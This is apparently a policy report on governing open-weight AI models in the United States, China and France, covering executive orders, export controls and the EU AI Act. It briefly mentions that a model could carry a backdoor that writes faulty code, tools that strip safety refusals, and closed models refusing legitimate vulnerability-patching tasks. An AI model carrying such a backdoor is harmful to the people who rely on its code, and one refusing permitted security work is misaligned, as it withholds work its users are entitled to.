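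CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts set the period of government access at 90 days, until industry figures and presidential advisers objected. One of those advisers, the technology investor David Sacks, said officials meant the order to cover only models with a clear jump in cyber capability, not each new version of an existing model.

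CAISI also has voluntary testing agreements with developers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since agreed to submit new models before release. The article does not list Meta or Nvidia, two of the largest American publishers of open weights, among these companies.

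### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Open weights became an urgent issue in Washington when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot said the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, news reports said the administration was considering measures against Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, described a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings that could discourage American companies from using the models without banning them outright.

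Dean Ball, who helped write the Action Plan as a White House adviser and now works for OpenAI, wrote on X that the government could apply such pressure without banning open models. Each agency could issue informal guidance, with little justification, that created enough uncertainty for regulated companies to back away. LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* reports that he saw both economic and security dangers in open models and thought nobody could govern them once they were widely available. His method would affect regulated organizations such as banks and hospitals, but it would do little to stop someone at home from using a downloaded model to help make a weapon.

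Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. LeMagIT later counted 77 signatories, and there were 133 by 28 July, according to an August 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Google and OpenAI joined after the first day, but Anthropic did not sign.

The letter's signatories argue that open models increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and spread AI to factories, hospitals and small businesses. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions". NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* reports that they also defend distillation, or training one model on another's output, as a legitimate technique distinct from theft. They admit that people can modify open models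 after release, but argue that openness helps researchers find weaknesses and improve defences. They say closed models also carry risks because they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

The argument about defence is strongest for cyberattacks. If an open model finds a hole in a piece of software, the software's maker can repair it and send the repair to users within days. A laboratory that learns from an open model how someone might make a virus more dangerous has no equally quick way to protect people, because a vaccine takes months at best. The letter's general case for open weights is therefore weaker when applied to publishing a model with a serious capability in virology.

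In a separate letter on 22 July, a group of 179 start-ups argued more narrowly that a broad ban would put many companies out of business. Huxiu reports that nearly half of the start-up products in their survey relied directly on Chinese open-weight models. The companies behind the survey would suffer from a ban, but this dependence is plausible because the models are cheap and among the most used.

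Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the other side and has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He has also suggested that Chinese models break American rules. Both sides have a financial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to cheaper open ones, while Nvidia gains when more people run models on chips of their own.

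The two positions overlap. A company that objects to premature restrictions accepts that restrictions might be appropriate later, and someone has to test models to know when. In June, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, and in July it signed the letter. The sides disagree about what should happen after a bad result. If the government can then stop publication, the review is a restriction, and the signatories would want to know how high the threshold was and who set it. Without that power, the developer and the public would learn of the danger, but the developer may still release the weights.

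### The exemption in August

On 4 August White House officials told leading AI companies how the voluntary programme would work and that it would exempt open-weight models. The framework may never become public, and the press reports rely on people familiar with it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, focuses on open models made by American companies, while the Bloomberg report focuses on Chinese ones. Both reports say the government asks to review only closed models with leading cyber capabilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might later review an open model if its capabilities advanced sharply.

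Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, made the administration's general argument for a light approach at a conference in Las Vegas. He said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of completing its own procedures. The exemption changes little for Chinese models, because Moonshot is very unlikely to give the National Security Agency an unreleased model, and CAISI can test the weights once they are public, as it has done with several Chinese models. It matters more for American models, because although CAISI can test those after release too, only a test before release could keep dangerous weights off the internet.

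Closed models have meanwhile come under tighter control. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC story, reports that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest closed models, although a White House official denied that it approves releases. Kitson's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) reports that an export restriction forced Anthropic to halt for two weeks before it received limited permission to release Mythos 5. The administration has thus intervened most with closed models, whose developers can still block requests, close accounts and withdraw the models.

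It is unclear whether the government could use export law to stop an American company from posting weights. The rules mostly don't cover published software, but officials could act before publication. The company might then argue that the Constitution protects publication as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about the source code of encryption software, but it later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, and it never issued a final ruling. The argument is harder to make for weights, because people can't read them as they can source code.

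### Chinese models and dangerous models

If Nvidia and Moonshot published identical weights, both releases would give the same help to someone trying to make a nerve agent. A measure meant to prevent help with weapons would have to treat them alike, while one meant to limit Chinese competition or influence would apply only to Moonshot's release.

By this standard, nearly everything Washington considered in 2026 was of the second kind. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to listed foreign organisations without a licence. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of improper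 distillation and of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. These accusations concern how Moonshot made Kimi K3, and proving them would not show whether the model can help with a weapon.

Some concerns about Chinese models involve security. A model could contain a backdoor that makes it write faulty code in certain circumstances, or it could favour the Chinese government's views. American companies might also depend on a supplier whose government could later put pressure on it. These are reasons to keep a model out of a ministry or a power station, but they are separate from the risk that a terrorist runs the same model on a private machine, which a purchasing ban would not prevent.

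Hindustan Times reported in November that the administration had so far taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that the government had added no Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List because of distillation. The Treasury and Kratsios's office have discussed a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources were unsure whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, and a federal government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

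The firmest action came in November, when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese developers had been renting through data centres abroad, as Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reported. The rule may delay the next Chinese model, whether or not that model is dangerous, but it does not affect American models or weights already published.

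### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in the summer, is the bill that would do the most about testing. It would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could stop a planned release of model weights, but it would come too late if issued after the weights were published.

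The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, is even less suited to open-weight models. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, but a company that publishes weights can't shut down other people's copies. The bill might not apply to open-weight models anyway, because it would cover a system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing and an operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that gives its model away may earn nothing from it directly. A proposal from Senator Mark Warner would have a federal standards agency test models and would ban software designed to bypass their safety controls. That ban could cover tools for abliteration, although such tools are easy to copy.

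Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but Trump can still veto their bills. As an alternative, Bessent has proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. It would be modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

State law already places some duties on publishers of open weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It covers publishing weights because it counts giving others a model to modify or copy as deployment. Developers must publish a report on a model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic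 risk, which the law defines to include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each false statement or failure to report can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Both laws depend on disclosure. In California, a company must disclose how it assessed an open model's weapons risk and what it found, but the law sets no level of risk at which the company must keep the weights private. The computing threshold also leaves out some capable models. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six times the number of parameters active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By that estimate, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about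 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for R1, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models may exceed the threshold, but developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a published model uses far too little computing to become a covered developer.

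The federal government has tried to limit such laws. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from adding requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline of changes that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet released the new text, and her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

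## Why does China support open weights, and where is it drawing limits?

The Chinese government, like the American one, encourages companies to publish open-weight models, and it has made them a larger part of its diplomacy. It closely regulates chatbots that serve the Chinese public, but those rules do not require developers to test whether a model can help with weapons before publishing its weights. In October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on the most capable models, with an easier procedure for companies that publish them.

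### State support

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The plan supports open-source communities that share models, tools and datasets, and encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' records. It does not order any company to publish weights.

Xi Jinping backed the policy in person on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, when he called on his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with observers who took the speech as a promise that open releases would continue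 whatever the risk. Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 plan, whose drafters could not have had large language models in mind.

At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and aims to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier to finance development. The organisation mainly offers access to models that anyone can already download, but China's Commerce Ministry has also promised to make it easier to export the technology that members need for training and joint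 projects.

Public money goes mostly to computing. Many Chinese cities give start-ups vouchers towards the cost of renting computing power, and several provinces have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. Little of this support depends on publishing weights. ByteDance, which keeps its Doubao models closed, can use the cheaper electricity just as Alibaba can.

Government demand has favoured open models more directly. In early 2025 local governments, hospitals and state-owned companies installed DeepSeek's models in large numbers, often on servers that manufacturers sold with a model already loaded. DeepSeek gained users and prestige, but the manufacturers earned most of the money because DeepSeek had already given its models away.

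### Why companies publish, and whether they are champions

Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy there, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind. R1 had shown that a company could become famous by publishing a model and then earn money from its API and collaborations. Li added that a Chinese company had no other way into the American market, where "people just don't accept your API".

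The chip shortage is another reason. Webster points out that a start-up with few chips struggles to serve customers and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own hardware or pay a host to run it.

Chinese companies differ on how much to publish. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. In January 2026 Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company between technical staff, who wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about API revenue. The dispute suggests that the state does not require publication.

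The four best-known publishers have different claims to be national champions. Alibaba has the longest history with the state. The government chose it in 2017 to lead a national platform for managing cities with AI, but regulators fined it 18.2 billion yuan (then about $2.8 billion) in 2021 for abusing its position in online retail. Z.AI has the clearest financial tie to the state, because several city governments' investment funds bought shares in it before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

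DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and won official favour largely after its models succeeded. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended meetings with the premier and then with Xi in early 2025. Moonshot has the weakest claim to the term, because its best-known backers are private companies, including Alibaba, and the state has mainly just allowed it to keep operating. The government has spread its support over several competitors, so the term describes them better as a group than individually.

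### The strategic case

China has much less computing power than the United States. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of the American total, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang cite 2025 AI spending of at least $350 billion by the four largest American technology companies and less than $40 billion by their Chinese counterparts. Publishing weights brings in outside developers, who adapt and improve the models at their own expense. This closes only part of the gap, because training the next model still takes chips.

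Open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers. According to Liang, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. DeepSeek could give Huawei early access to a model in private, but publishing the weights lets any chipmaker adjust its products to run the model well.

Foreign adoption is a third aim. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to also accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". This may not work, because a government that has downloaded Qwen can alter it, ignore the norms and keep using it even if relations with Beijing break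 down. China would have more leverage over customers of a closed service, because it could cut off their access. With open weights, its influence depends on goodwill and demand for the next version.

Open weights also protect Chinese institutions from dependence on foreign providers. A ministry, bank or army unit with its own copy can run a model offline and fine-tune it on classified data, and nobody can withdraw the service. Cheung and Wang argue that this is why open weights suit a government that counts sovereignty and economic development as parts of national security. But a Chinese ministry could get the weights of a closed Chinese model under a private contract, so only the other reasons explain why the state wants everyone else to have them too.

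Some people in the industry think the security risk is small. A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use them at a scale that would threaten China. The United States has the computing power, but it also has stronger models of its own. This argument is reasonable for large-scale threats to the Chinese state but weaker for weapons assistance, because a small group needs only one running copy and can rent the hardware for it.

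### Strict rules for chatbots, few for weights

Chinese law regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials generally expect companies to meet these requirements for public chatbots, and they test the chatbots before launch.

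Technical requirements from February 2024 explain how to do the assessment and list 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover the whole list, and its model must decline at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. The requirements also advise companies to watch for the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but they include no test for this. A national standard with a similar approach took effect in November 2025.

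The 2023 measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering a service to the public in China. A laboratory that only uploaded weights to Hugging Face could therefore argue that it had nothing to file. The large developers run chatbots in China, so they go through the filing process, and some of the political training it encourages stays in the weights they publish. But the process assesses a hosted service with its filters in place, so it does not measure what the model can do once somebody has removed its refusals.

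The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 deals more directly with weapons. Chinese cybersecurity bodies issued it in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. It warns that training data include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which could help extremists design and make them when combined with tools that let a model look up further documents. It also warns that flaws in a published open-source model spread to the products people build on it, and that publication makes it easier for criminals to train a harmful version. The framework recommends precautions, but it has no legal force and does not require models to pass a test before publication.

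In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed voluntary commitments through a Chinese industry association. The commitments include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but no regulator enforces them. A company could satisfy all of the rules above and still publish a model without measuring how much it would help someone build weapons.

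### Kimi K3 and the argument over tiers

The Chinese authorities tolerated the open release of even a model as strong as Moonshot's Kimi K3. In blind tests by developers, it beat every rival on a leaderboard for front-end coding, which means programming what users see on a screen. Moonshot then uploaded the full weights a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights.

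Webster reasons that the government could have stopped the release, by legal or other means, so officials cannot have seen an unacceptable risk in it. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether anyone in government tested the model for weapons assistance or just assumed it was safe. Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a clampdown, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely cause.

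Chinese scholars have been discussing "tiered governance", in which more capable models face stricter rules. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic open-source technology would file with a regulator, while frontier developers would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology at the core of national security would in principle stay closed. By late July, the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the public through a commentary account.

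The proposal most directly about weapons comes from another scholar, Huang Li, who wants a list of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of a biological or chemical weapon. Taken literally, this could cover many models with ordinary knowledge of chemistry. Officials would need a threshold, probably based on how much help a model adds beyond what is already available, and a way to test models against it before release.

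None of this had become law by August 2026. But the Commerce Ministry had already met Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting their strongest models, according to Cheung and Wang. Officials also raised the possibility of making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology. As far as the reports show, they were worried about losing the technology.

### The draft export catalogue

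On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed additions to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The catalogue dates from 2001, and the government has often used it to protect industries where China is strong. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The July 2025 edition added methods for making lithium-ion batteries (English version: CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025).

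The new draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The public comment period closed on 15 November. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Akin, still treated the draft as a proposal on 20 November, and China does not seem to have published a final version by early December.

For large models, the main entry covers the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for efficient training and use. A company would need a licence to export these if the model meets any one of three tests:

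- Training took at least 10^26 computing operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations at the time of export.

Separate entries depend on the training data. China classifies information as "important data" if a leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and has a smaller, more sensitive category called "core data". A company would need a licence to export a model trained on important data and could not export one trained on core data. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that there are exceptions for important data that anyone may lawfully obtain, and for models in which important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training set. The second exception also requires the developer to meet further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the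 data.

A company's obligations would depend on how it shares a model. The Commerce Ministry told reporters that the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows the proposed treatment of a model that meets one of the three tests, based on the ministry's answers and a summary in National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

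| How the company shares the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach it through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version runs on users' own devices | Outside the controls; "lightweight" has no definition yet |
| A foreign customer receives the weights | Needs an export licence |
| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
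| The company publishes the weights for the first time | Needs a licence, which would be automatic |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. The exclusion for published technology covers only what is already public, so a company about to release a new model would use the simplified licence instead. According to the ministry, exports under this licence could go ahead almost as soon as the company reported them. The ministries have not yet said who would qualify or what a company would have to submit.

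Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology in the draft, a requirement that lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. Registration doesn't require approval, and each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found no precedent for interim registration in earlier revisions. It reports that companies must state the recipient, user, purpose and level of secrecy on the form. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which could include publishing weights online.

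Registration has not stopped releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relayed a state media report of 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed their open releases and foreign licensing. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, the same state media account said the revision was not simply meant to restrict AI exports. Both statements came from a government outlet that wanted to reassure companies and investors, but two releases within a week suggest that the procedure was quick.

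### Which models would the thresholds catch?

No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the largest at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. The threshold, which is the same in California's law and the rescinded American diffusion rule, has little effect for now on companies that are short of chips.

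Four models in Epoch's data exceed the 2-trillion-parameter threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. They can do so while falling far short of 10^26 operations because of a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters at each step. By Alibaba's usual naming system, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. On the same estimate as for DeepSeek's V3, it would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly twelve times V3's total. If all its parameters were active, it would need about 7 trillion.

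DeepSeek and Z.AI had no models above 2 trillion parameters in October, though both had some near or above 1 trillion. Their models could still meet the ranking test, the vaguest of the three. The draft does not name a ranking body, and the ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding might have counted in July. If the ministries accepted OpenRouter's figures, the three Chinese models that led its usage table in October would qualify regardless of size.

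The weights of Kimi K3 were public before the draft appeared, so they would fall outside the controls, but Moonshot's unpublished training code and checkpoints would be covered. A successor of the same size would need the automatic licence before release. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to release large models before the catalogue becomes final, and that they could design later ones to stay just under 2 trillion parameters. But Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that Indian businesses that rely on DeepSeek and Qwen cannot be sure how the final rules will affect future releases.

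### Protecting technology or preventing misuse?

The ministry's spokesperson said that non-state actors or malicious groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, which would threaten "the shared security of humanity" (as translated in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). Analysts interviewed for the same state newspaper's *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mentioned the aim of preventing the outflow of core technologies.

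Some entries in the draft are clearly aimed at misuse, such as the ban on exporting AI tools that write malicious code and disguise it from detection, and the licence requirement for tools that find software vulnerabilities. ChinaTalk sees the controls on large models mainly as protection for intellectual property, and the details support that. A model's popularity and training efficiency have commercial value but are poor guides to whether it is dangerous. A less popular model with 500 billion parameters and unusual skill in virology could escape control under all three tests.

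China's treatment of publication also reflects a wish to control valuable technology without giving up the benefits of openness. A foreign company that wants the weights under a private contract would need an ordinary licence, while a developer that releases them to the whole world would get an automatic one. To prevent misuse, publication should face the stricter rule, because officials can check a named customer but not an unknown downloader. The American diffusion rule also favoured publication, for the same reason.

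The draft could still help prevent misuse. It would require companies to complete a legal step before publishing their largest models, and American federal law has no such requirement. The ministries could later make the automatic licence conditional on a pre-release evaluation for weapons assistance. They gave no sign of planning this in their October explanation, and it would slow a procedure they have promised to keep fast.

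The biomedicine part comes closest to addressing biological or chemical weapons, though neither the ministry's answers nor Akin's list of the entries mentions such weapons by name. It would ban the export of two kinds of pathogen technology. One is gain-of-function modification, or altering a microbe's genes to give it new or stronger abilities. The other is directed serial passage, in which scientists grow a microbe in one host after another so that it adapts. Ron Fouchier's team used passage to make bird flu spread between ferrets, so a Chinese laboratory with a similar method probably could not export it. The ministry's reasons are public health and national biosecurity, and the exceptions for other biomedical technologies do not apply.

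This ban was written for laboratory methods, and applying it to a general-purpose model that can explain them would be a strained reading. The AI entries do not fill the gap, because the dangerous uses they single out are cyberattacks. The developer of a Chinese model that could guide a beginner through serial passage would be subject to the same automatic licence as for any other model of that size.

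The catalogue could still affect China's duty under Resolution 1540 to control weapons-related technology on national lists. If China added the weights of large models to a control list, other governments could argue that the duty covers any of those models that can help with weapons. Chinese lawyers could reply that the catalogue belongs to trade law and is separate from the country's controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They could add that the catalogue no longer covers weights once they are public, which is also when a weapon-maker could first download them.

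## Can France back Mistral and meet its European duties?

France supports Mistral AI, its leading developer of open-weight models, with public investment, contracts and presidential praise. The European Commission, rather than the French government, supervises the company's models. It enforces the duties that the European Union's AI Act has placed on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. These duties fall on Mistral, so France does not break the Act by backing the company. It is less certain that European supervision can stop a dangerous open-weight model.

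### Money, contracts and endorsement

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, joined the company's first funding round two months later and has invested again since. It is also working with Mistral, Nvidia and an Emirati fund on a large data-centre campus near Paris. Private investors have put in far more. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, supplied €1.3 billion of a €1.7 billion round in September 2025. Mistral's latest round raised €3 billion, and Samsung is a new investor, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

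Under European law, Bpifrance can buy shares on terms that a private investor would accept, but France generally needs the Commission's approval to give a company a large subsidy.

The state is also a customer. France Travail, the public employment agency, announced a partnership with Mistral in early 2025. In January 2026 the Armed Forces Ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed forces and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

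President Emmanuel Macron has personally promoted Mistral. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, he told television viewers to download its chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. Mistral is closer to a national champion than any single American or Chinese developer, because France has no other comparable developer for the government to support.

### France's part in writing the law

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required developers of large models to assess and reduce risks before release, including when they published the weights. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first.

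Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser and shareholder in the company. Supporters of the French position argued that heavy duties would crush a young European company before it could compete. Critics answered that exempting the developers of general-purpose models would leave smaller firms responsible for flaws in models they had not built and could not inspect.

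The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. It set some binding duties for all developers and stricter ones for the most capable models, but it also eased some rules for open-source developers and let companies show compliance by following a code of practice. Macron complained a few days later that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent. France still voted for the text with the other member states in February 2024.

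Later that month, Mistral launched a closed flagship model and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, since Mistral had presented itself as Europe's open alternative to large American technology companies. Mistral has sold closed models alongside its open ones, so its interests do not always match the case for open weights.

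### The sovereignty argument

France has no developer of closed models that rivals OpenAI or Anthropic. French banks and ministries that want the strongest closed models have to rent them from American companies. Those companies can refuse access, and the US government can order them to end it.

In May 2026, Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access to its Mythos model. In early June, the US government told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from the model, and the company took it offline until the administration lifted the ban at the end of the month, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. A bank with its own copy of a model would not have lost access to it.

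Mistral also argues that closed models may refuse to help security teams, which often have to prove that an attacker could exploit a software flaw in order to repair it. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that in one test of finding, reproducing and patching real flaws, the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% because they declined tasks. Open weights let customers set their own policy on refusals, but they let attackers do the same.

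The sovereignty argument, like the Chinese one, supports having the weights more clearly than publishing them, because a ministry or bank could get them under a private contract. Publishing them helps the many smaller users who could not negotiate such a contract, and it attracts outside developers, who may then prefer French technology. It also helps a company whose models trail the leaders in quality to compete by offering users more control.

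A French firm that runs a Chinese model, such as Z.AI's GLM, on its own servers is just as safe from an American cut-off as one that runs a French model. Mistral itself began offering GLM 5.3 to its customers in August 2026. The advantages of a French model are that its developer is subject to European law and that there is less worry about hidden Chinese influence. However, Mistral still trains its models on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

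### What the Act exempts, and when the exemption ends

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, from the systems that companies build with it. Every provider of such a model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. It must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and give information about the model to companies that build on it.

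Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the two documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must also let people use, modify and distribute the model freely. The reasoning is that publication already provides much of the information the documents would contain.

Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Large 4 has a more restrictive licence. Users may download, modify and host the model but need a commercial licence to sell access to it through an API, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not count as open source if it requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Large 4 therefore probably does not count as open source,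 even though anyone can download it.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through products built on a model. Its preamble mentions lower barriers to developing or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other companies may learn how a model works from its published weights and architecture, but publishing them does not make the model less dangerous, so the reason for the exemption no longer applies.

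| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The duties in the last row come from Article 55(1). They apply to providers of the most advanced models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

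### How the 10^25 presumption works

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in California's law and China's draft catalogue. Training Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024 took almost four times the European threshold, but well below the higher one.

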